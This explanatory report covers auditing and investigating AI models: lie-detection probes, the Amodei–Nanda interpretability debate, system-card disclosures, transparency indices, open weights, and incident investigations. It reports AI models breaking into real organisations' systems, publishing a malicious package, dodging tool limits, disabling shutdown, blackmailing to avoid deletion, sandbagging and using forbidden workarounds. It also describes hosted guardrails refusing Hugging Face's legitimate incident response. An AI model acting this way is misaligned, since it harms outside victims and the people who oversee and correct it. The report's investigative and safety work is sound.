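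The tools that did best in AuditBench also need more access than a public chatbot gives. A tester can skip the chat format or write the start of the model's answer only if the developer's interface allows it. An outsider convinced by AuditBench would still have to ask the developer for that access.

### How much access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues measured how much a probe improves with each added level of access to a model. Their method requires a task with known answers. They trained a probe for every combination of access level, number of queries and probe size, and recorded how well it did. The lowest level of access is the model's answer alone. Higher levels add the probabilities behind that answer, then the hidden layers one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. Curves joining combinations that performed equally well show how much of one resource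 can replace another. They ran each combination 64 times, with different random starting points and samples.

In two of the three tasks, the score is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than an honest one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Task | Models tested | Effect of more access | Effect of more data and a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
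| Estimate the gap in a classifier's treatment of two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with more queries (for larger probes), and by 0.02 to 0.10 with a larger probe |
| Detect that a developer has reported the answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Score rises from 0.50 by about 0.19 on average | More queries help up to about 100 per model; a larger probe rarely helps |
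| Detect lies | Four open-weight language models | The hidden layer nearest the output adds 0.13; each further layer adds 0.01 or less | Thirty times more transcripts add 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them; a larger probe adds 0.035 at most |

The location of the evidence helps explain these differences. A gap between two groups is a difference between averages of the model's answers, so an auditor can measure it from the answers alone and mostly needs more of them. A substituted answer looks just like a real one, and nothing in a plausible answer shows which input it belongs to. Probes that used only the answer therefore did no better than chance, however many queries they had.

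Lie detection is the clearest case of diminishing returns from access to more layers. A probe given one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, the score was 0.98, so deeper layers could add little. On this evidence, a developer that objected to exposing the whole network could offer activations from a single layer without weakening the audit much.

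Auditors would have to check that trade-off for each model. Probe scores kept improving with deeper layers on Mistral's model, but not on the other three. Using only the text of the replies, the probes scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, so the same access rule would be much more useful in one audit than in the other. The experiment used at most a few thousand short, labelled transcripts from models of up to 72 billion parameters, and Goyal and colleagues leave open how the curves would look for larger models and other kinds of audit.

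### Probes that fail on new kinds of lie

The high scores for lie detection came from lies like those in the training set, where the model was instructed to deceive. Goyal and colleagues then tested the probes on three sets of lies that arose differently. In the first, the model denied knowing something after a user stated a harmful purpose. In the second, under that kind of pressure, it picked a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. In the third, it misdescribed itself in a persuasion game.

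With the most data and full access, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. On the changed answers, the average was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. More training data usually made the probes slightly worse at new lies. On the changed answers, they did best with word probabilities and no activations.

A likely reason is that the probes had partly learned to recognise when a model had been told to lie. If so, extra activations and examples only helped them recognise that situation more precisely. Nobody had told the shop's agent to deceive anyone when it reported that the clean-up was finished. A probe trained on lies told on instruction might give that report a low score, which the inspector could mistake for a sign of honesty.

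### Amodei and Nanda

The dispute over how far such methods can go became public in spring 2025. In April, Amodei argued that behaviour is unreliable evidence of whether a model is deceptive, since a deceptive model would behave well when it mattered. He compared testing for deceit through behaviour alone to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wanted a check-up for AI, similar to an MRI scan, that would very probably reveal a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He would "bet strongly" on having it within five to ten years, but feared that powerful AI might arrive sooner. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

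Neel Nanda, who leads a similar research team at Google DeepMind, answered in May with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025). He did not expect interpretability or any other current line of research to make the monitoring of superintelligent systems highly reliable, by which he meant roughly a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He had once believed that interpretability could do this.

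Nanda accepts that faking its internal processes would be harder for a model than faking its answers. But he objects that people list the faults of black-box tests and then assume that interpretability has none as deep. Interpretability tools make errors even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. It is also hard to prove with them that a model isn't deceptive, because an inspector who finds no sign of deception may have missed it. Nobody can say whether understanding 90% or 99.99% of the network would be enough to rule it out.

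A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Someone replied that published explanations had captured no more than 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of models they set out to explain.

Another commenter doubted that internal evidence could convince other people that a model was deceptive. The sandbagging game partly supports this, since the blue team couldn't convince itself. For someone who has to defend a finding before a regulator or a court, the difficulty of convincing others may be a bigger obstacle than any inaccuracy in the tools.

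Nanda still wants to use interpretability alongside other methods. It fails in different ways than they do, so a combination should catch more problems than any single method. He also did not rule out a breakthrough, particularly if AI systems came to do much of the research.

The experiments mostly support Nanda's doubt that an inspector can certify a model free of deception, since no tool in the sandbagging game or AuditBench came close to doing so. They also support Amodei's more limited point about behaviour, because the blue team found useful evidence in Cedar's activations but none in its transcripts. An incident investigator usually asks a much narrower question than whether a model is deceptive, such as whether it had registered a particular ban at a particular moment. A probe can help answer that question even if nobody ever develops a complete scan.

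Research teams have since moved towards these limited questions. In December 2025, Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models in favour of methods it could test on concrete problems. In a talk at the time, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited work on a Claude Sonnet model in which simple steering did better than complex methods. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called boring but effective. Its host, Wiblin, reported that Nanda now thought the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

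Anthropic's team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team's main aim had been to understand the network fully, but that most of its effort now went into work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. He gave two reasons that matter to investigators: models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and inquiries into incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

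### Internal measurements in system cards

Anthropic's 2026 system cards show how a developer uses these methods on its own models. In February, Anthropic described its interpretability work on Claude Opus 4.6 as experimental. The April card for Mythos Preview had a whole section on the model's internals. *White-Box Interpretability* reports that the company ran an automated monitor over reinforcement learning transcripts and flagged those with extreme readings.

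*Section 4a*, another summary of that card, reports that when Mythos Preview broke rules, its activations regularly contained representations of rule-breaking, concealment and manipulation, even when its written reasoning contained no hint of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes some of this behaviour in earlier versions of the model. For example, when the model was asked to stop one evaluation job, it shut down others as well.

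In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that measurements of its internals indicated that it was aware these actions were transgressive. Someone with only the transcript might conclude instead that the model had misunderstood the limits of its task. If Anthropic is right, stating the rules more clearly is unlikely to be enough to fix the problem.

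Internal methods can also change how a test score should be interpreted. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on one test, but 8% when researchers subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested. A developer who reported only the 0% would have given a false impression of the model.

The overall verdicts changed much less. Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals in Mythos Preview, though it said risks remained. It rated the alignment risk from Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, as very low. The July *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 repeated that rating and reported no new concerning alignment properties. The rating later rose to "low" for the 5.1 models, after disclosures about behaviour. In the published cards, then, internal measurements have mostly served to explain bad behaviour that somebody had already seen.

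An outsider testing the claim about Mythos 5 would need to know how often the same representations appear when the model does nothing wrong. A feature for rule-breaking might also be active when a model reads a security policy, or when it considers a forbidden shortcut and rejects it. The outsider would then want Anthropic to weaken the representation and count the destructive actions again, as it did with the emotion vectors. If the count didn't change, the model may well have represented its action as rule-breaking, but that would not explain why it took the action.

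## Deciding what to publish when a model is released

Anthropic published its measurements of Mythos 5 in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, risks and tests. Readers cannot repeat those measurements because Anthropic keeps the weights private. Outsiders' ability to check a model after its release depends on what the developer publishes.

| Item | What a reader can check | What the reader still has to take on trust |
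|---|---|---|
| System card | Which risks the developer tested for, and how the results compare with the previous model's | That the developer ran the tests as described and left out nothing unfavourable |
| Safety framework (the developer's own rules for all its models) | Whether a release followed the rules, if they are specific enough | That staff apply the rules when no outsider is watching |
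| Risk report (the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) | Whether the conclusion follows from the stated evidence | The evidence itself, much of which stays inside the company |
| System prompt | Whether an odd behaviour comes from a standing instruction | That the published text is the one in use |
| Evaluation transcripts | Whether the grader scored the runs correctly, and whether the model recognised the test | That the developer did not pick the runs |
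| Weights | How the model behaves, and what happens inside it | How it came to be that way, and whether a hosted copy is the same |
| Training data | Whether it contained test questions or dangerous material | That the published set is complete |

Readers can hold a developer to its promises only if the promises are specific. OpenAI promised to limit further losses of monitorability but gave no figure, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it has kept that promise. Companies also change system prompts often, so a copy published on release day soon goes out of date. A public, dated log of prompts would have let anyone check xAI's explanation that a changed prompt caused Grok's remarks about South Africa.

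Transcripts are probably the most useful thing a closed developer could publish without giving away the model. If a reader checks 200 randomly chosen runs and finds no grading mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the grader's error rate is below 1.5% (the 3/n rule). Publishing every run would be risky, because later models might train on the transcripts and learn to recognise the test, and some runs contain dangerous instructions. Publishing only a random sample, drawn by someone outside the company, avoids most of these risks.

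Developers can make some useful disclosures with little downside. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a 2026 guide to open models by Tse, Galeev and colleagues, recommends that developers state in the model card whether a model uses extended reasoning, whether the safety monitor reads all of that reasoning or only the final output, and what risk the monitor misses. The proposal suits closed models equally well. A company that keeps raw reasoning private, to deter copying or to avoid pressure to tidy it up, could still publish these facts.

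### What developers actually publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of developers' transparency. The team scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what each had disclosed about its main model, the resources that went into it and its use. Seven companies submitted reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the team searched public documents with some help from an AI agent. Two people scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average, so a score partly reflects how much effort a company put into taking part.

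The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Among frontier developers, Google scored 41, OpenAI 35 and Anthropic 46 (one passage gives Anthropic 43, but 46 fits the published average). The Index covers the companies' main models as of May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, so it doesn't reflect cards published in 2026.

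Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated, but the 17-point drop is weak evidence for this. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same as in 2024, 55 were new, and the team made some of the others stricter. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI also joined the list. The disclosures that stopped are better evidence. AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, and fewer companies described the stages of training. The number of companies willing to submit a report fell from 14 to seven, even though the team asked more of them.

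For safety, the answers to particular questions matter more than the totals.

| What the company published about its main model | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of ability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating them | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, at the time of release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating them | 1 |
| Names of the outsiders it hired to assess risk | 5 |
| Thresholds at which it would consider a risk unacceptable | 7 |
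| Tests of whether its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating them | 0 |
| Overlap between the training data and the tests | 0 |

The last row weakens the second row. A model that has seen the test questions in training may score well without having the ability, and a reader who repeats the test will get the same inflated score. The reader can detect this only with the training data or an honest account of how much it overlaps with the test.

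Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary by the Index team, attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency. IBM shows that a company can answer nearly every question and stay in business. But IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and a frontier developer has far more to lose by revealing its methods. Wan and colleagues themselves observe that the models thought to have used the most compute come from the most secretive developers. Copyright lawsuits are another deterrent. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one, and a detailed list of training data could help the next plaintiff.

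### What open weights let an investigator do

Suppose the online shop's coding agent had run on an open-weight model. The investigator could download the model the same day and rerun the deletion without asking the developer. They could train a probe to detect the model's representation of the employee's ban, weaken that representation, or fine-tune a copy to look for hidden abilities. A second investigator could repeat this work on the same model a year later. With a closed model, the developer would have to agree to keep the old version running.

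To rerun the agent exactly, an investigator needs the model's weights, the agent's full input, the format in which the software passed that input to the model, and the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The investigator must also confirm that the weight files are the ones the agent used, for instance by comparing checksums, short codes that change if any part of a file changes. Since the output can vary between runs, a single rerun in which the agent deletes nothing proves little.

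If the software firm rented the model from a hosting company, the copy an investigator downloads may differ from the one that deleted the database. Hosts often round the weights to save memory (quantisation), and they may add filters, instructions or further training. The published files don't include these changes, so the investigator still needs the host's records, much as they would for a closed model.

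The weights also don't show whether training rewarded careless deletion. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. It does mention a Swiss public consortium that released its national model with data and training code. In the Transparency Index, the open-model developers IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 80 points, while the three best-known, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged about 30.

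Even so, outsiders have learned much of what they know about model internals from open weights. The sandbagging game, AuditBench and the lie-detection experiments of Goyal and colleagues all used open-weight models, because researchers could examine their internals without permission. It is uncertain how far the results apply to the newest closed models. Open models trail closed ones by only a few months, but in that time closed models could develop problems that no open model has yet.

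### The safety case for openness, and the misuse case against it

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. They first argue that if anyone can examine a model, more people will look for its faults, and they can check the developer's claims instead of relying on a few contracted evaluators. They add that testers can attack the model with the same tools real attackers would use, and that defenders can adapt it and run it on their own machines, so they depend less on a handful of companies.

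The same freedom allows misuse. Anyone can fine-tune a downloaded model until it stops refusing harmful requests. This takes only a small number of harmful examples, which the model itself can write if prompted. Running and retraining the largest models still takes money and skill, but one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for others to use. The developer cannot see who uses the altered copy or recall the original. If it discovers a fault, it can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to install it.

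Technical defences are only partly effective. Removing dangerous material from the training data seems to be one of the most durable, because fine-tuning cannot restore knowledge that a model never acquired, but a user can still supply the missing information in the prompt. Methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model have done worse. Researchers have undone some of the best by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

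Tse and colleagues therefore want developers of open models to test the worst version that a well-resourced attacker could make. Suppose a model complies with 2% of dangerous requests as released and 70% after someone strips its safeguards. A company that keeps the model behind an interface can plan for the 2% rate if its controls hold, but one that releases the weights has to plan for 70%. So the threshold at which an ability counts as dangerous should be lower for an open model.

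The framework sorts releases into three zones:

- Green: the developer can publish the weights, because even altered versions pose an acceptable risk.
- Yellow: it should restrict access or release the model in stages.
- Red: it should suspend the release.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Security partners tested the model first, then other users got access through an interface, and Z.AI released the weights last. Staging gives testers a chance to find a serious fault while the developer can still hold the model back.

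A reader could not easily check which zone a model belongs in. Under the framework, the zone depends on an overall judgement of the model's abilities, the likely attackers, where people will use the model and how well society could cope. Two honest developers could weigh these factors differently, and a developer that wants to release its model has a reason to weigh them in favour of release.

The framework also recommends comparing a model with what is already available, so that a release is judged only by the risk it adds. This is sensible for a single model, but each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each increased the number of people able to carry out an attack by 5%, the total increase would be 63%, even though no single release looked alarming. Tse and colleagues acknowledge the problem and want periodic reviews of the cumulative risk.

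Their list of risks leaves out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That may be right for present models. But a developer that found a dangerous hidden aim in a closed model could at least stop serving it, so their point about recall seems to apply here too.

### How Hugging Face's responders used an open model

The July attack on Hugging Face showed that an open-weight model can also help people investigate something other than the model itself. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. It first tried leading models through commercial services. Because the log contained many real attack commands and malicious code, the services' guardrails, which couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker, blocked the requests.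 Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July, from Hugging Face's later technical account, that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that they had refused "a large part of that work".

Hugging Face then ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The team used it to reconstruct the timeline of the attack, trace which credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Neither the attack data nor the credentials left the company's systems.

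On 20 July, Fortune (2026) quoted David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, as saying that the guardrails "actually impaired defensive security" and that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese ones perform. Hugging Face drew a narrower conclusion. It advised defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an incident, and wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

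The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that guardrails can hinder responders. It doesn't show that this harm outweighs the guardrails' benefit, since GLM-5.2 would presumably have helped an attacker with the same material. Commercial providers could reduce the problem by approving known responders in advance, although the responders would still have to send sensitive data to another company. GLM-5.2 also didn't reveal who was behind the attack. When Hugging Face published its account, it didn't know which model the attackers had used. The attack turned out to have used closed models at OpenAI.

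### Whether publication makes anyone accountable

Many demands for openness assume that people who can see a system will understand it and so be able to govern it. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, list ten limits to this ideal. Exposing an organisation may change nothing if it is immune to shame, as data brokers have largely been. An organisation can also publish so much that the important information gets lost, by accident or on purpose. Disclosure also leaves individuals to find and interpret the information. Ananny and Crawford would rather examine how software, people and institutions work together than rely on looking inside the software.

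The owner of the online shop is in roughly this position. If she reads the system card before choosing a coding agent, she learns how the model did on the developer's tests, but probably not how often the finished agent deletes the wrong database. If a figure alarms her, she can choose another agent, but she cannot make the developer fix this one. *Transparent to whom* makes the general point that, without a critical audience, nobody can hold an algorithm accountable.

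In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. Suppose a developer promises that its agent leaks files in fewer than 0.1% of runs, and a published test shows two leaks in 1,000. Critics can't prove from this test that the promise is false, because an agent with a rate of exactly 0.1% would leak at least twice in about 26% of such tests. The developer can't prove that it is true either, because the data are compatible with a rate of 0.6%. So publishing the result doesn't settle the dispute until someone decides which side must prove its case.

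Cen and Alur also think that results from querying a system are more conclusive than other evidence about it, because an auditor can attribute them directly to the system. On this view, documents help an auditor decide what to test but don't replace the tests.

The best reply to these criticisms is that some readers have the skill to examine a company's evidence but need the company to publish it. cheema's complaint about evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2 used figures that Anthropic had published. Outsiders know that grading a model's reasoning can teach it to cheat silently, partly because Google reported the result of its experiment in a safety card. Neither company had to answer its readers, but without the cards, readers would have had much less to question.

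Public comparison can also change what companies disclose. Every company that the Index scored in both 2023 and 2024 published something new in the second year. The later decline in reports suggests that embarrassment alone doesn't keep companies disclosing. Customers may have more influence. On Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* page, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses get about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they built their models. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers take on some of a model's risks and therefore ask harder questions. This is weak evidence because there are only four such companies, but it fits the critics' view that disclosure works when the audience can act on it.

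### A checklist for judging a release

- *Version.* Does the card identify the exact model tested, and does the product run that model with the same safeguards?
- *One claim, followed to its source.* Take the safety claim that matters most to you. Can you find the number of runs, the grading method and enough detail to repeat the test?
- *Bad news.* Does the developer report results that count against the model, with examples?
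- *A rule it could have broken.* Does the safety framework name a result that would have stopped the release?
- *Missing items.* Compare the documents with those for the previous model. If a test or a figure has disappeared, does the developer explain why?
- *Open weights.* Did the developer test a version with the safeguards stripped out, and did it publish checksums and instructions for running the model exactly?
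- *Someone who can act.* If you found a serious fault tomorrow, who could make the developer fix it, and would the published evidence be enough to persuade them?

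## Investigating an incident step by step

A system card describes how a model did in the developer's tests, but not why an agent did something harmful in a particular run. To work that out, an investigator has to examine the records of that run, run the same model again and, often, check its training records.

In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived anyone or colluded, and whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances. It also wants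 them to determine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the planned remedy addresses the cause.

METR thinks outsiders investigating an incident must be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and search the training data with a model prompted to recognise similar incidents. In a deeper investigation, they would also retrain a model without the suspect data to see whether the behaviour changes. All this could take weeks or months, so METR also sees a use for narrower early inquiries that give the public the basic facts.

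Anthropic used most of these methods on its own models between July and October 2026. In the main cases, Claude models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. In four incidents, models broke into real organisations' systems.

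### Preserving the evidence

The investigator first has to stop anyone from deleting or altering the records. This requires authority over the records but not the right to read them, so the parties can agree to it before they settle anything else.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum post about finding out why models misbehave, says that replaying a run requires at least the full message history and snapshots of the file system. Ezell and colleagues also ask for activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. They propose including some of this in incident reports and having developers and deployers keep the rest for investigators who request it. After the deletion at the online shop, the software firm would have to save the exact scaffolding code and tool settings, and the developer would have to save the exact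 model. An update to any of these the next morning could make the deletion impossible to reproduce.

A replay is only approximate if the agent used live websites, which may have changed since. Investigators can have another language model simulate the tools' replies, as Anthropic did in some of its tests, but the model under investigation may detect that the replies are simulated.

Gaps in the saved records often become apparent only weeks later, when the investigator reruns the model from a saved point and never sees anything like the original behaviour. Without complete records, the investigator can't tell whether an instruction is missing, the model has changed, or the original behaviour was a rare event.

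Investigators may need records months after an incident. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 caused one of the four break-ins in January, and Anthropic discovered it in August. Both incidents came from the company's own testing and internal use, and it still had the transcripts. If they had happened in customers' sessions under Anthropic's 2025 default of 30-day retention, the transcripts would probably have been gone.

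Keeping every customer's sessions for a year would solve this but would greatly reduce privacy. Agents' logs contain private messages, passwords and other people's files. Somebody could steal the logs, and a court can order their release, as one did with the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge the tension between rigorous analysis and privacy without claiming to resolve it.

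A reasonable compromise is for developers to keep records of their own tests and training for years, and to delete customers' sessions quickly unless a monitor, a user or a victim reports a problem. The monitor would then largely determine which sessions are kept. When Anthropic searched about 481 million internal transcripts for further incidents, its first filter picked out 9.2 million, almost all of them harmless. An equally selective filter on customers' sessions would keep about one in 52 beyond the normal period. A stricter filter would keep fewer sessions and miss more incidents. With any filter, the record of an incident is lost if nobody notices the problem before the session is deleted.

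### Establishing the sequence of events

An investigator should not assume that the reported incident was the only one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. By the next day, Anthropic had found three break-ins. It reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

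The search relied on an AI agent and was fast, but the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August because it was assembling material for METR's independent review. The missed transcripts contained the fourth incident.

Anthropic then ran the search of 481 million transcripts. The filter selected transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. This turned up the four known incidents and no others as severe. That is only modest reassurance, because the people who designed the search knew what the four looked like, and a search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

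Once investigators have the right transcripts, they can put the actions in order. Claude Mythos 5's run contained 1,881 actions. At about action 30, the model reached the internet using login details it had found inside the exercise. A document in the exercise said an employee would install a certain Python package, but the package did not exist on PyPI, the public registry that most Python software comes from. By action 69, the model had decided to publish a malicious package under that name. It spent most of the next 1,300 actions trying to open an account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. After it published the package, 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used these to enter a security company's live database.

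This step needs complete transcripts, including tool calls and their results, but not the model's weights. Ideally, investigators also have the records of everyone the agent dealt with. Mistakes usually show up as conflicts between two records. In September, Anthropic first wrote that the package had stayed on PyPI for about 90 minutes and that another model had penetrated several neighbouring systems. It soon corrected the time to less than an hour and the number of systems to one.

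Victims' records may contain very little about an incident. Philadelphia police found the false tip in their website's records only after Anthropic told them about it, because the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Only Anthropic's records could show that a model had written the tip, and that the model's task had been to make up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out.

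The company's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, groups the cases into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching webpages. Anthropic considers these much less serious than the break-ins. It left out the organisations' names and many details, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders have little information to check that judgement against.

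### Listing rival explanations

The order of events narrows down the causes but seldom leaves only one. Ezell and colleagues adapt a method from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes, from an individual's error to the organisation's practices. In their version, the agent's design makes some failures more likely, circumstances trigger one, and an error in the agent's processing is the last step before the harm.

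| Factors | What they include | A possible cause of the shop's loss | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding | Training rewarded a finished clean-up whatever else the model deleted | Training records, code, the model itself |
| Contextual | The task, the tools, the information available | The request did not make clear which tables held test data | Inputs, tool settings, permissions |
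| Cognitive | Errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The agent took the live database for a copy | Chain of thought, reruns, activations |

Several of these can be true at once. A vague request might cause no harm if the agent asks before it deletes anything. Ezell and colleagues accept that some factors fit two categories, since the categories are meant to help investigators find remedies.

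The Claude incidents had several contextual factors besides the open internet. The instructions never said which systems were off limits. Claude Opus 4.7's fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. Another model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, lost its target because the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it, and it tried seven more times.

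Investigators also have to consider what the model was trying to do. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a harmful act misalignment if the model knew it was going against the user's intent, and a mistake if the model did not realise it was causing harm. The difference affects the remedy. A simple filter that asks the user to confirm any destructive command might be enough for a confused model, but a model that meant to do harm would look for a way around it.

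The post lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more benign explanation. When testers planted defamatory material about Anthropic in Claude Opus 4.5's search results, the model invented different results. It had mistaken the material for the kind of malicious instruction it was trained to ignore, though its behaviour looked like deceit on the company's behalf. In other tests, models solving maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism against instructions, but stopped once researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority. In 86% of runs, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed a line telling it to consider what the situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals.

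These cases are good reason not to infer bad intent from a bad act. They are not a random sample, though, so nobody can use them to estimate how often alarming behaviour is benign. It is also generous to call some of them benign. One entry attributes Mythos Preview's overly aggressive actions to an excessive drive to complete the user's task, but Anthropic's September assessment cites reckless actions by the same model as an example of misalignment.

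Anthropic's first account of its incidents made them seem more benign than they were. In July, it reported that Claude had attacked real systems because the model believed they were part of the simulation, and judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it withdrew this account and admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs.

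A list of explanations is poor if it includes only those convenient to whoever wrote it. To write a better one, an investigator needs the raw reasoning, the documents and conversations with staff. The post argues that even a monitor that correctly answered every yes-or-no question about a model would not replace readable reasoning, because investigators use the reasoning to work out which questions to ask.

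### Testing the explanations

The main test is resampling. The investigator cuts the transcript just before the harmful act, changes one item, and has the model continue many times. If the model commits the act less often than it does with the unedited transcript, the item probably influenced the act. An ordinary account may not be enough, because the investigator has to give the same version of the model an edited history that includes its earlier reasoning.

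The same post describes a complete investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. The model had to add an automatic check to a code library and then save its change, but many existing errors in the code blocked it. In 13% of runs, instead of fixing the errors, it used a workaround that the instructions ruled out. Its reasoning included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

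Kimi used the workaround less often when there were fewer errors, as we would expect if it was avoiding effort. It never said that somebody else in the same position should leave the errors alone, which it should sometimes have said if it had misunderstood the task. To check whether Kimi would hide what it had done, the researchers then let it choose the scope of a review, knowing that a narrow review would miss the workaround. Kimi was no more likely to choose the narrow review after cheating than after honest work.

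The investigators concluded that Kimi was lazy and found no substantial evidence that it was misaligned. They accept that they could easily be wrong, because Kimi might have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice of reviews.

### What the tests showed about the Claude models

Mythos 5's written reasoning pointed to an honest mistake, since it kept describing the internet as simulated. At action 81, however, the model wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step, it wrote that publishing the package on the real registry would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was probably in a simulation.

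Anthropic checked whether the evidence had been too hard to interpret. It showed each tool output on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the systems as real in about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the signs, but during the task it explained them away or passed over them.

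The company then edited the transcripts of three of the incidents:

| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the network was real, just before it settled on its plan | It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%; the rate of actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | It never continued on the original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the package |
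| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing that the company was years old | It acted against the company in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of which only read data |
| Internal research model | Permission to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed | It always gave up within four turns of losing its target |

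Strong signs that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote but did not make it attack less often, which suggests that it was not attacking only because it took the target for a simulation. Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real, and assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. More evidence that it was real therefore made no difference, but evidence about permission did. For the research model, having no way out of an impossible task seems to have mattered a great deal. The same misconfiguration had exposed different weaknesses in different models, so a single verdict on all of them would have been wrong.

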